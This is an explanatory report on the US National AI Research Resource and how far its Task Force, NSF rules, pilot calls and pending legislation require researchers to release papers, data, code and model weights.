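# What the National AI Research Resource asks of its users and partners on openness

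## What the National AI Research Resource is and what "open" can mean in it

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States government programme that gives researchers and students computing power, data, AI models, software and training for work on AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research at universities, leads it with other agencies, companies and non-profit organisations. The NAIRR opened as a pilot in January 2024, a year after a federal advisory committee published a plan for a much larger version.

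The programme exists because cutting-edge AI research has become expensive. Training a large model takes many specialised processors and a great deal of data, and most universities have neither. The NAIRR Task Force, an advisory committee, made the fullest case for the programme in its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). It argued that large companies, national laboratories and well-resourced universities had come to dominate access to computing and data, and that this was drawing talented people out of academic research. It noted that private investment in AI had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell. These figures support the argument only loosely, since founders can lack many things besides processors. The Task Force also worried that a narrow group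 of researchers would bring a narrow range of ideas and be more likely to build biased systems. It proposed a shared facility for people at US universities, non-profits, startups and small businesses.

All of this concerns what researchers receive. It settles nothing about what they must release afterwards.

### From the 2020 Act to the pilot

Congress ordered the plan in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It told NSF to set up the Task Force in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. The Task Force started work in June 2021 with 12 members, drawn equally from government, academia and private organisations. Two members from private organisations worked for future partners in the pilot. Andrew Moore ran Google Cloud's AI business, and Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.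 The group held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 experts, and published an interim report in May 2022 and the final one in January 2023.

The final report put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, with $750 million invested every two years to keep the equipment current. An independent Operating Entity would run the NAIRR day to day for $55 million to $65 million a year but would not own all the machines. Universities, agencies, companies and others would supply computing and data as services, and the Operating Entity would connect them through a single portal.

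The Task Force also suggested a pilot that could start while the full version was still being built. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to launch one, and within about a week NSF had gathered agencies, academics and companies to start designing it. The pilot opened on 24 January 2024. NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, listed 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropies as partners.

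The Task Force had assumed that Congress would appropriate money and that agencies would then choose suppliers through funding competitions. For the pilot, the executive order instead had NSF pool what agencies and companies were willing to contribute. This difference matters for openness because contributors can attach conditions to what they give.

### The pilot's four parts

NSF divided the pilot into four areas of work:

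- NAIRR Open gives researchers access to a range of AI resources through the pilot's portal, with a common process for allocating them.
- NAIRR Secure, which the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead together, serves research that needs protection for privacy or security, such as work on health records.
- NAIRR Software looks at how to make the partners' software, platforms and tools work together.
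- NAIRR Classroom covers education, training, user support and outreach.

The name "NAIRR Open" is easy to misread. It comes from the Task Force's design, which had two security zones, NAIRR-Open and NAIRR-Secure. Each zone would have one set of security and access rules for all its computers, networks and data. NAIRR-Secure's rules would be strict enough for legally protected data. In NAIRR-Open, users would sign in once to use whatever the Operating Entity had allocated to them, under practices that the open science community had developed over two decades.

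So the word describes how people get in and what kind of data they may handle there. It does not by itself oblige anyone to publish anything. The NAIRR Task Force did want the open zone to be consistent with federal open data and open government policies, but those chiefly govern how agencies handle their own information. A researcher could train a model in NAIRR Open, keep it private, and break no rule that the zone's name implies. (The Task Force's recommendations on openness proper are in another part of its report.)

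### What can be open

At least five different things in an AI project can be open or closed, and people use the same word for all of them.

A publication is open if anyone can read it without paying. Data are open if others can obtain the material that the researchers used to train or test a model. Open code lets another team see how the researchers processed the data and ran the experiment, and run it again. A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal workings and train it further, while someone with only API access can just send questions to the owner's servers and read the replies.

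The fifth thing is the set of resources the NAIRR provides to its users. "Open" here describes who may apply to use them. A supercomputer can be open to any qualified researcher in the country even if all the output produced on it stays private.

In the NSF's launch announcement, two partners used "open" in different senses. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called for "a truly open approach" and pointed to a large training dataset the institute had released and a language model it was about to release. Nick Clegg of Meta wanted researchers to have "open access to cutting edge AI technology", which concerns who gets to use the technology. A reader could easily take the two statements for the same commitment.

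As a contribution to the pilot, the AI company Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change API access to its Claude model, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. Suppose one of them has Claude sort thousands of flood reports by cause, then publishes a free article and posts the reports and scripts online. The publication, data and code are open, but the model is not. Readers can query Claude if Anthropic lets them, but they cannot download or inspect it, and if the company retires that version, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

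Conversely, a team might train a model on patient records in NAIRR Secure and publish the weights, while the records stay closed by law. Calling either project simply "open" or "closed" would leave out most of what an outsider wants to know.

### The 2022 public access memo

The government's general policy on publications and data applies well beyond AI. On 25 August 2022 Alondra Nelson, then performing the duties of OSTP's director, sent all federal agencies a memorandum on the research they fund. *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research* (Nelson, 2022) recommended that agencies make publications and their supporting data free to the public without delay. Agencies were to have policies to do this in force by the end of 2025.

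The earlier White House memo, from 2013, had let publishers keep articles behind a paywall for 12 months and applied only to agencies spending more than $100 million a year on research. Nelson's memo dropped both limits, but its wording was softer. *A New OSTP Memo* (2022), in The Scholarly Kitchen, observed that it made larger changes "with less directive language" than the old one, and its operative verbs are "recommends" and "should". The memo is addressed to agencies, so it applies to researchers only when an agency writes it into the conditions of a grant.

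Peer-reviewed journal articles always count as publications under its definition, but papers in conference proceedings only "may" count, at the agency's discretion. This gap matters more in AI than in most fields because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

The definition of data is harder to apply. Nelson defined scientific data as recorded factual material that the scientific community accepts as good enough "to validate and replicate research findings". The definition excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses, drafts and physical specimens. It doesn't mention code or model weights, so an agency has to decide whether they count as scientific data.

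The narrower reading of "factual material", which excludes computer programs and trained models, seems more natural. The phrase is an odd description of a program, and not a much better one of a trained model, which researchers make from their data. There is still a fair argument for including them, because nobody can check a paper's claim about a model's accuracy without the model, and a file of weights is a record of something. Even on the broader reading, agencies may allow exceptions for intellectual property, privacy, security and the terms of data use agreements. The memo's notes also say that sharing should protect confidential business information and US competitiveness, so a researcher who wanted to withhold a valuable model could cite several grounds.

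### What NSF made of it

NSF put its version into effect in two steps. On 8 December 2025, according to the University of Utah's *Navigating Public Access Policies*, the agency began requiring grant recipients to share all data supporting a publication when it appears. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026), a notice of 22 January 2026, removed the 12-month delay and requires authors to deposit the accepted manuscript in NSF's public repository by the day of publication. The notice covers refereed conference papers as well as journal articles, which closes the conference gap for NSF-funded work.

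It also goes further than the memo does on code. NSF had previously "encouraged" investigators to share software. Under the revised text, it appears to expect them to share software publicly, along with primary data, samples and teaching material. Applicants who want an exception must set it out in the data management plan they submit with the proposal. This expectation is weaker than the flat requirement for manuscripts, and grant recipients normally keep the intellectual property in what they make.

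Model weights are not mentioned. They might count as software or as "other supporting materials" created under the award, and an NSF programme officer could reasonably classify them as either or as neither.

One limit on the policy's reach that matters for the NAIRR is timing. The new rules apply to awards that NSF made on or after 22 January 2026, and UW–Madison Libraries' *NSF Public Access Updates Now Avaialble* (2026) advised researchers that work under older awards will probably stay under the older policy. A team that joined the pilot in 2024 on the basis of a 2023 grant could therefore keep its article behind a paywall for a year.

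NSF's notice is also limited to grants and cooperative agreements. A researcher who receives only computing time or model credits through the pilot may have neither. In that case, any duty to publish would have to come from the pilot's own terms or from another funder. Funders differ in whether they have new policies in effect. SPARC's *2022 Updated OSTP Policy Guidance*, a tracker the open-access advocacy group last updated in May 2026, listed 20 agencies or parts of agencies with new policies in effect and nine without. The nine included four of the pilot's partners: the Department of Defense, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

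### Whether the rules still hold in late 2026

The memo appears to be still in force, but it may be repealed. In January 2026 Congress asked OSTP to report on its "process of repealing" the document. STM, the academic publishers' trade association, described the request as non-binding in *OSTP to review potential "repeal" of Nelson Memo* and said that the administration was reviewing its options. By May, OSTP was apparently going ahead with the repeal, and the House Appropriations Committee wanted NSF to pause its new public access policies until it was done, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Scholarly Publishing Costs Under Scrutiny by Trump Administration*. Much of the objection to the memo is about cost. OSTP estimated in 2022 that taxpayers were covering between $390 million and $789 million a year in open-access publishing charges.

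Agencies have carried on in the meantime. Marcum wrote in an October 2026 keynote abstract, *Two Truths and a Lie*, that most major funders had updated their policies and begun to implement them.

Repealing the 2022 memo would not automatically undo NSF's policy, because the agency tied its January notice to a different authority, the plan it drew up under President Trump's May 2025 executive order on "Gold Standard Science".

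NSF is also replacing the whole rulebook that contains the policy. The June 2026 draft still required researchers to deposit manuscripts and datasets immediately but barred them from spending grant money on publication costs. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funks* called this a contradiction. Depositing a manuscript costs nothing, but some journals allow immediate deposit only if the author pays for open access. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported in November that NSF had withdrawn the bar on publication costs after receiving more than 3,200 comments. NSF will reconsider the bar once the White House budget office finishes its own rules for all federal grants.

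The replacement was still pending on 24 November 2026, when FASEB, a federation of biology societies, submitted its *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026). FASEB thanked NSF for removing a conflict with NSF's "immediate public access requirement", which it treated as settled. A paper from an NSF grant awarded now therefore has to be free on the day it appears, and the data behind it normally have to be released with it. NSF also expects the code, but has left open whether model weights must be shared.

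## What the Task Force report recommended on openness

The Task Force had no power over researchers. It would disband within 90 days of submitting its report, and it addressed most of its advice to an Operating Entity that did not exist yet. The NAIRR could not require researchers to release anything until Congress had set up the programme, NSF had chosen an Operating Entity, and the Operating Entity had turned the advice into a rule for users.

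The report's advice on openness is short and appears on pages 26, 28, 33 and 34. The draft law and sample metrics in the appendices give some idea of how firmly the Task Force meant that advice.

### Papers, data and code

The broadest statement on openness is on page 26, in a passage about scientific integrity. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the Operating Entity's policies to "reinforce the expectation" that researchers make the "data, code, and publications" from federally funded work public "to the extent possible". It also expected users to follow the public access policies that agencies were then rewriting in response to the 2022 public access memo.

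The word "reinforce" implies that the expectation already existed. For code it barely did in January 2023, three years before NSF wrote one into its own rules, so listing code alongside data and papers was a real advance. But the phrase "to the extent possible" undoes much of that advance. The Task Force didn't define what counts as possible or say who would decide, so a researcher who preferred not to share code could give almost any reason.

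It is also unclear whether the sentence covers researchers who receive computing time but no federal grant. The more natural reading includes them, because federal money would pay for most of that computing time under the Task Force's plan. The draft law resolves this by covering all research that uses NAIRR resources.

On page 26, the report also makes a more definite proposal, for a public register of projects. Each entry would give the project's name, expected public value, team, data, research questions, methods, and planned deliverables with their dates. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, had asked for something close to this in its comment on the Task Force's interim report. It wanted the NAIRR to disclose all its research and partnerships. The government published the comment in *NAIRR RFI 2022 Responses* (2023).

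A register would at least let outsiders notice when a promised dataset never appears. Under the draft law, officials "shall" publish the register and update it at least every three months. The draft law has no requirement about a project's results as definite as this one about its plans.

### Open source and its exceptions

The NAIRR Task Force recommended on page 28 that the Operating Entity and resource providers adopt "the principle of open source for products developed with Federal funds". Taken alone, the sentence concerns the organisations that run the NAIRR and the software they write to run it. However, one of the exceptions is for small businesses that use the NAIRR while on SBIR or STTR awards, which are federal grants for research at small companies. This suggests that the rule also applies to users, since they would otherwise need no exemption. The Task Force also switched from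 "principle" in one sentence to "requirements" in the next, which makes it hard to tell how strict the rule would be.

The small-business exception makes sense, since a startup that sells software can't reasonably give it away. The exception in effect covered every startup and small business among the NAIRR's primary users, because the only ones the Task Force listed (page 22) were those with SBIR or STTR awards.

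The other exception, for "cases where data are protected", could cover only the protected data or everything made from them, and the Task Force didn't say which. If a team trains a diagnostic model on hospital records, for example, it has to withhold the records, but it could usually publish the training code without exposing any patient. The weights are a harder case because a model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data.

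On page 28, the Task Force also recommended that research products in general, not just software, be free "through the NAIRR" as long as they are "reasonably mature and documented", by which it meant production-level resources. "Through the NAIRR" could mean free only to people with a NAIRR account, but the Task Force probably didn't intend to exclude the public, since it also wanted a website where anyone could find an index of datasets and code from the community without signing in.

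The maturity condition is the bigger limit. Much academic code is a set of scripts that worked for one paper on one machine, and hardly any of it is production-level. Waiting until a tool is finished makes sense for people who want to build on it, but people who want to check a paper need the messy scripts that produced the result.

Kapoor, Kshirsagar and Narayanan (2021) were mainly concerned with checking results. In *National AI Research Infrastructure Needs to Support Independent Evaluation of Performance Claims*, a summary of their comment to the Task Force, they warned that companies sell AI products that cannot work as promised, and that researchers using AI often make overly optimistic claims that others fail to reproduce. They wanted the NAIRR to include public infrastructure for testing such claims. Their summary doesn't mention requiring users to release code or models, but testers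 will often need both, and the maturity condition would let researchers withhold code and models when their work is least reliable.

The Task Force seems to have been thinking mainly of software that other people build on. Its examples were TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used toolkits for building AI models. The companies that made them could have kept them proprietary, and the Task Force credited their release with much of the field's growth. It also suggested that professional developers package research software for long-term use, with help from existing programmes at NSF and other agencies. That would help the software mature, at least in the projects the developers pick.

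### A commons with rewards

The NAIRR Task Force proposed an "AI data commons" (pages 33 and 34), a shared collection of data, models, tools and workflows that users would contribute and look after under common terms of use and a review system. It also considered hiring a commercial marketplace to do this. It thought a commons would probably suit a federally funded programme better, but wanted the Operating Entity to try out the service and evaluate it within the first five years.

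Contributing would be voluntary. Researchers who curated data or shared code could receive public recognition, "preferential access to NAIRR resources", or both. Preferential access might work well as an incentive, since most applicants come for computing. However, the Task Force wrote only that the Operating Entity could offer it, and didn't include the idea in its chapter on allocations. That chapter says an applicant for a large allocation would describe the work, its funding and the computing it needs, but doesn't list a plan for releasing the results.

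The interim report of May 2022 was firmer than the final report. In its comment, Anthropic quoted the interim report's recommendation that the allocation of resources "should be designed to incentivize contributions" to other users or to the public good. Anthropic suggested that, for very large projects, reviewers could consider whether researchers intended to contribute their systems back to the NAIRR for others to study. It thought these projects should get about 30% of the NAIRR's computing capacity. The final report keeps the general idea of rewarding contributors but includes nothing as specific about how reviewers should treat them.

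The Task Force also planned something more modest than the commons for the first months. At launch, the NAIRR would need a system for publishing datasets, each with a permanent identifier, but the Task Force set no such minimum for code or models. Data integration and curation would get $10 million in the first year and $5 million a year after that, out of the Operating Entity's annual $60 million.

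### Models and misuse

Only one sentence in the report states a general expectation of public release, and its list, on page 26, omits model weights without explanation. "Research products" on page 28 could well include them. The omission is a little odd, because the NAIRR Task Force expected people to share models. It included them in the commons, and on page 23 it mentioned that users could download "data or models from a repository" without spending credits. It also expected researchers to train large models. The NAIRR would have at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters, and enough capacity at the start for up to 40 teams a year to work at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

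People already disagreed about whether to publish model weights. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group in Oxford, addressed the question in *NAIRR RFI 2022 Responses*. They expected academics to want to share the models they trained on the NAIRR, and worried that criminals or propagandists would misuse some of these models. For example, a language model could make a large misinformation campaign much cheaper.

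Heim and Anderljung proposed that the NAIRR host models and let researchers use them through an API. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply to use the riskier ones. The NAIRR could limit how researchers queried or modified a model, and monitor for suspicious activity. Heim and Anderljung added that the NAIRR could expect any model trained with its computing to be accessible on the platform. That would go further than the Task Force's recommendation, since page 26 of its report doesn't mention models. But it would be less open, because the team wouldn't have to share the weights with anyone else.

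API access would let a great many researchers examine models they could never afford to train. Heim and Anderljung estimated that one study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of computing. Research on a model's internals is harder to support this way because it ordinarily requires the weights. Heim and Anderljung wanted the platform to support such research too, but the host would have to give researchers far more than the ability to submit prompts.

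The final report contains no hosting scheme of this kind. It describes users downloading models from a repository, which is closer to what Heim and Anderljung were worried about, although the commons' terms of use could impose some restrictions.

They also wanted safety review to become stricter as a project used more computing. Researchers on a small project would sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. Large projects might face outside audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and rules about publication. They based the level of review on computing because a model's performance tends to rise with it, while the model's uses are hard to foresee. They conceded that the thresholds would need to differ by field, since a leading model of protein folding needs much less computing than a leading language model. Anthropic likewise asked for an enhanced review of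 the social effects of compute-intensive projects.

The NAIRR Task Force's final report recommended stricter approval standards for larger requests. It proposed an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members, who would help write the criteria for judging proposals and evaluate how researchers used the resources they received. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had asked for technical and ethical experts as advisers in its *AI Policy @🤗: Comments on U.S. National AI Research Resource Interim Report* (2022). The advisory boards roughly meet that request. The draft law would add audits of research for safety and trustworthiness.

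The Task Force report doesn't call for a decision about release once a model exists. The exceptions on page 28 cover small businesses and protected data, but not dangerous capabilities. If a university team had a mature, well-documented model that turned out to be good at writing fraudulent messages, the Task Force's advice would favour publishing it. The team could cite the phrase "to the extent possible" as a reason not to publish, or the Ethics Advisory Board might offer advice. Perhaps the Task Force expected the review of proposals to stop such projects before they started. But the GovAI comment pointed out that the abilities of large models are surprising and hard to predict. If so, a review of the proposal comes too early to identify them.

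### Government data and privacy

The argument over government data was about how much to open. Agencies hold records on health, transport and other subjects that researchers would like to use, but many are about identifiable people. The Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of data in policy, supported a single portal to repositories across the government and closer coordination of agencies' open data plans. Consumer Reports also wanted better datasets available to the public, but warned that combining data from different sources can make individuals identifiable. It asked the NAIRR to anonymise data as far as possible and give researchers only the data their project needs.

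The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, asked OSTP and NSF in its comment to put human rights and civil rights at the centre of the plan. It also repeated its 2021 requests that the NAIRR devote significant resources to protecting privacy and limit partnerships with companies.

One proposed compromise was to make access depend on how sensitive the data is. Heim and Anderljung credited this idea to *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford white paper by Ho, King and colleagues (2021). They credited the same paper with a proposal to give agencies something in return for access to their data.

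The NAIRR Task Force adopted tiers as well. Protected data would go into NAIRR-Secure, under a set of rules called the Five Safes:

- Safe projects: reviewers approve the research before it begins.
- Safe people: users sign security agreements and complete training, and the NAIRR monitors their access.
- Safe settings: the work takes place on a centrally managed platform.
- Safe data: the NAIRR guards against security breaches and against anyone working out who is in the data.
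- Safe outputs: the NAIRR controls and monitors whatever users export.

The last rule limits openness most directly. A researcher in NAIRR-Secure couldn't post a results table until it had passed a check, and the same would presumably apply to a trained model.

Contracts could restrict release further. On page 35 the Task Force recommended data use agreements between the organisation that supplies restricted data and the one that receives it. These agreements normally settle who may publish, who owns any new dataset derived from the data, and how intellectual property is handled. A data owner could use one to keep a derived dataset private, and the recommendation on page 26 would allow this because it applies only "to the extent possible".

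These are substantial answers to the privacy worries, and the Task Force added others. Every user would take annual training on privacy and civil rights. The Operating Entity would quarantine datasets with legal or ethical problems and archive retired ones so researchers could study their biases. The Task Force also thought the first release of the NAIRR would probably support only open data, because the legal work on sensitive data takes longer. Contrary to EPIC's other request, it encouraged partnerships with companies.

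### The draft law and the metrics

In Appendix J, the NAIRR Task Force drafts its recommendations as statutory language. Under Section 5605(f), officials "shall establish policies" on open source and public access. The policies are required, but they only have to "encourage" open source for the software that runs the NAIRR and the software that researchers develop with it. For research, the policies are "to ensure public access", in line with the 2022 memo or its successor.

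So the rules would be firmer for papers than for code, and the section doesn't mention weights. It is also badly drafted. Read literally, it requires officials to establish policies "to encourage" and then "to ensure public access", and a lawyer could argue that "encourage" governs both halves. The wording is more likely a slip, because the Task Force gave the second half its own verb.

Similarly, the draft requires the NAIRR to set up a commons for sharing "data, code, and models" but doesn't require anyone to contribute to it.

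Appendix I lists examples of how an evaluator might measure the NAIRR's success, including publications, patents, awards, new startups, and the earnings of people who work on AI research. The entries closest to openness are the number of high-quality datasets available through the NAIRR and the number of tools for trustworthy AI developed with it, though a tool need not be public to count. No entry counts released code or models. These are only examples, and the NAIRR's governing bodies would have set the actual measures later. Still, an Operating Entity judged by this list would get credit for its users' patents and startups but none for the model weights they published.

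### The CREATE AI Act

Congress has been considering its own version of the law, the CREATE AI Act, since 2023, and has freely edited the Task Force's text. The version of the 2023 Senate bill that a committee approved in the previous Congress kept terms such as "Operating Entity" but replaced the draft's Steering Committee with a subcommittee under OSTP's director. Section 5605(f) is therefore good evidence of what the Task Force wanted, but not of what Congress would enact.

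The 2023 bill didn't become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new one in March 2025. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) described it as similar to the old one apart from a new section. A bipartisan group of four senators introduced a companion bill on 29 April 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

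The House science committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026, after replacing the 2025 text with an amended substitute. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed that as the latest action in early September. Until Congress passes one of these bills, neither "encourage" nor any firmer wording on open source has the force of law for the NAIRR. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

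## What the pilot requires of the projects it supports

The pilot's organisers could set conditions for computing time in their calls for proposals, without waiting for Congress. They have issued two general calls for research projects. The first came from NSF and the Department of Energy in January 2024 and closed on 1 March, as Dillon (2024) of the San Diego Supercomputer Center reported. It produced 35 projects, each meant to finish within six months. The second opened on 6 May 2024 for twelve-month projects. It runs until the pilot ends or the resources run out, according to the *NAIRR Program* page of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF).

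### Results and products

In the first call, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants that "all project results must be open and publishable". This requirement was firmer than the Task Force's general expectation, which applied only "to the extent possible". The organisers said they wanted "pre-competitive" results, roughly, findings that many groups can use before anyone has a product to sell. They expected teams to publish in "the open scientific literature" or otherwise make the results public, and each applicant had to say where and when.

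Results "must" be publishable, but the organisers only expected teams to publish them. They presumably wanted results to be published as well as publishable, since an unpublished finding is hardly open. "Open scientific literature" is also a looser phrase than "open access". It can mean any work that is neither classified nor proprietary, which would include articles in subscription journals, so the rule is less clear about paywalls than about secrecy.

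The first call did not cover the release of data, code or weights. Applicants had to describe the datasets and software they would use, including whether the software was open source, but not what they would share afterwards.

The later call fills much of that gap. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for the university's researchers, repeats the rule on results and adds an expectation that teams make "all project products publicly available, to the extent possible".

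A result is something a team found out, and a product is something it made. If a team reports that its model detects wildfire smoke in 94% of test images, that figure is a result, while the model, the labelled images and the training scripts are products. The team must share the figure, but it can argue for withholding the products.

There are decent reasons for the softer rule. A team can almost always report a finding without exposing confidential information, but releasing a dataset is more likely to expose it. Release also costs money, because someone has to clean up the code, document the data and answer questions. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot supplies infrastructure but no research funding, and applicants should already have money from elsewhere. But Columbia's version of the call leaves "to the extent possible" undefined, as the Task Force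 did, so the phrase also excuses a team that never gets round to releasing its data or code.

The firm rule would cover a trained model if the model itself counted as a "result". That reading was possible, though strained, under the first call. It is much less plausible under the later one, which treats products separately and less strictly.

Michael and Middelkoop (2025) later gave applicants a shorter version of these terms in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a briefing from the university networking consortium Internet2. They said that results must be open and "actively shared with the community", and told applicants to include a public dissemination plan. Their slides omit the expectation about products, but slides are summaries, and the expectation probably still stands.

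### The calls beside the Task Force report

| | Task Force report (January 2023) | First call (early 2024) | Later call (from May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Expected, to the extent possible | Expected; openness of the findings is required | Expected; openness of the findings is required |
| Data | Expected, to the extent possible | Not mentioned | Expected as a product, to the extent possible |
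| Code | Expected, to the extent possible | Not mentioned | Expected as a product, to the extent possible |
| Weights | Not mentioned in the general expectation | Not mentioned | Not named, but apparently expected as a product, to the extent possible |

The entry for weights in the last column is an inference, because Columbia's wording doesn't list what counts as a product. A trained model is the most obvious product of an AI project, so the term probably covers weights. If it does, the pilot went further on weights than the Task Force did in its general expectation, and further than NSF's grant rules, which don't mention them.

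### Commercial projects and other restrictions

The first call has something like an exception for commercial work. A lead researcher who expected a project to produce intellectual property with commercial value was to "work directly with" a computing provider that could accommodate it.

It is unclear how much this exception allows. On a narrow reading, the researcher must find a provider whose terms let the university keep its rights, and the results must still be made public. A team seeking a patent could do this by filing an application before publishing. On a wider reading, the researcher and the provider can agree to keep results private. The sentence's position right after the rule that everything must be open suggests this wider reading, but the organisers never wrote that such results could stay closed. They also set no common standard, so two teams with similar inventions could get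 different answers from different providers. Columbia's guide doesn't mention the exception, although it refers readers to a fuller list of expectations.

Applicants also had to declare other restrictions in advance, such as export-controlled code, proprietary datasets or personal health information. By September 2025, the list that Michael and Middelkoop presented included proprietary "outputs" as well, which seems to conflict with the rule that results must be open. It makes more sense if "outputs" means products, in which case the organisers expect some teams to keep theirs proprietary.

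### Who would notice

The pilot's website lists every supported project with its lead researcher, institution, title and abstract. By 2025 the entries also covered the resources each project had received. The listing is less detailed than the register the Task Force proposed, which would have included planned deliverables and their dates. The pilot collects a dissemination plan from each applicant but doesn't include it in the public listing. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the listing whether a team promised to release a dataset, which they would need to know to check whether it kept that promise.

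Reviewers have little reason to press applicants on their dissemination plans. According to Michael and Middelkoop's briefing, reviewers judge a proposal on its fit with the pilot's focus areas, its readiness and feasibility, the need for the resources, the team's experience and the estimate of computing required. The quality of the dissemination plan isn't a separate criterion. A weak plan also isn't among the six common pitfalls the briefing lists, which range from bad formatting to failing to show that the team is ready to work at the scale it proposes.

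Teams on the first call then had to submit updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, followed by a three-page final report. The later call moved the second update to six months. Neither the first call nor Columbia's guide specifies whether the final report must list released data, code or models, and neither mentions a penalty for releasing nothing. Researchers can apply for further allocations, and the organisers could then hold a poor record of releasing work against them, but the published review criteria don't include that record.

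### Open source as a reason to win time

Openness has more influence on which projects the pilot chooses. The first call favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI, such as testing models or making them easier to interpret, and did not list open-source development among its aims. One of the 13 focus areas in the May 2024 call was "Creating open-source foundation models for specific applications". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks.

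By September 2025 the organisers had cut the list to six areas and widened this one to "open-source AI tools, models, datasets, and methods". Few university groups can build a foundation model, but a team with a modest labelled dataset or a program for testing other people's models now fits this area. Fit with the focus areas is a review criterion, so a promise to release something can help an applicant win computing time.

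This does not bind the other projects. A team that applies under the heading of combining AI with simulations makes no such promise. Both lists also include work on sensitive data, which often cannot be released in full.

### An example from a hospital

A hypothetical university team receives a twelve-month allocation under the later call. It downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 80,000 discharge summaries from the university's hospital to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. Projects roughly like this exist. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) reported that the first round included one on computer vision in hospitals.

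Projects have to make their findings open. If a team finds that a hospital's model works badly for patients who speak little English, withholding that result at the hospital's request would break the pilot's rule. The team should also publish a paper, though a preprint or a public technical report would satisfy the rule's wording.

The code is a product, so the team should release it if possible, which it normally is. Withholding it out of habit would fall short of an expectation but would not break the firm rule.

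The team didn't make the records, so they are hardly a product of the project, and health privacy law would stop the team from posting them. The labels that the team's doctors added are a product, but they may be useless without the notes they describe. The team could publish a description of the data, or perhaps artificial records with similar statistics.

The rule is least helpful for model weights. A model fine-tuned on clinical notes may reproduce pieces of them, and the hospital's data agreement or the original model's licence may limit what the team can share. The team could test the model for memorised text and publish it if the tests found none, or it could decide that no test is good enough and withhold the model. Either choice seems consistent with "to the extent possible", and the call names nobody to decide between them.

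The pilot requires the team to be open about its findings, but only expects it to share the paper, the code and possibly the weights. Under the first call, it would have expected only the paper. If an NSF grant awarded since January 2026 pays for the research, NSF's rules on manuscripts, data and code also apply.

### What the projects have released

The pilot has grown quickly. In the NSF article *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates put the number of awards at more than 150 by late 2024. In September 2026, NSF reported a total of over 800 research projects.

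These totals count projects, and NSF's announcement gives no matching figure for the datasets, programs or models those projects produced. It also gives no evidence of how many teams met the later call's expectation or relied on the qualification.

The word "products" means different things for the projects that Bates describes. David Baker's group at the University of Washington received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to train AI on interactions between antibodies and other proteins. Its main product would be a trained model, which other laboratories could use directly if they had the weights. Doctoral students at the University of Utah were testing whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. The useful products to share from that project are the tests and the scores.

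A University of Michigan team was combining its own model of molecular properties with large language models, partly through OpenAI, to look for energy storage materials. The team could release its own model but not OpenAI's. Bates describes the three teams' plans but not what they released, so these cases illustrate the rule but don't show how it worked in practice.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

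The Trump administration kept the NAIRR and, in its stated policy, tied it to open models. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House plan of 23 July 2025 as copied in the policy database AGORA, places the NAIRR under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". In that plan, the White House argued that rigorous academic experiments often depend on access to a model's weights and training data.

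The plan's recommended actions for the NAIRR are all about supply. The government would work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the pilot, and would build a lean organisation to run the NAIRR. It would also use the pilot to help develop a financial market for computing, so that academics and startups could buy large amounts without signing long contracts. The White House wrote that whether to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". A university team that trains a model on the NAIRR is also a developer, and this section of the plan has no separate rule for such teams.

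The White House plan is more demanding about data. Its science section recommends requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that their AI models use. It also recommends that reviewers of new proposals consider the impact of datasets from an applicant's earlier funded work. This would give researchers a concrete reason to release data well, and the pilot's review criteria have no equivalent. But these are recommendations to agencies, and it isn't clear that someone who receives only computing time counts as federally funded.

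### The operations centre

Within weeks, NSF acted on the plan's call for a permanent organisation. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), published on 2 September, opened a competition to run an operations centre, the closest equivalent so far to the Task Force's Operating Entity. The winner would build a new portal, support users, bring in data and models, and gradually take over work from the pilot's separate teams.

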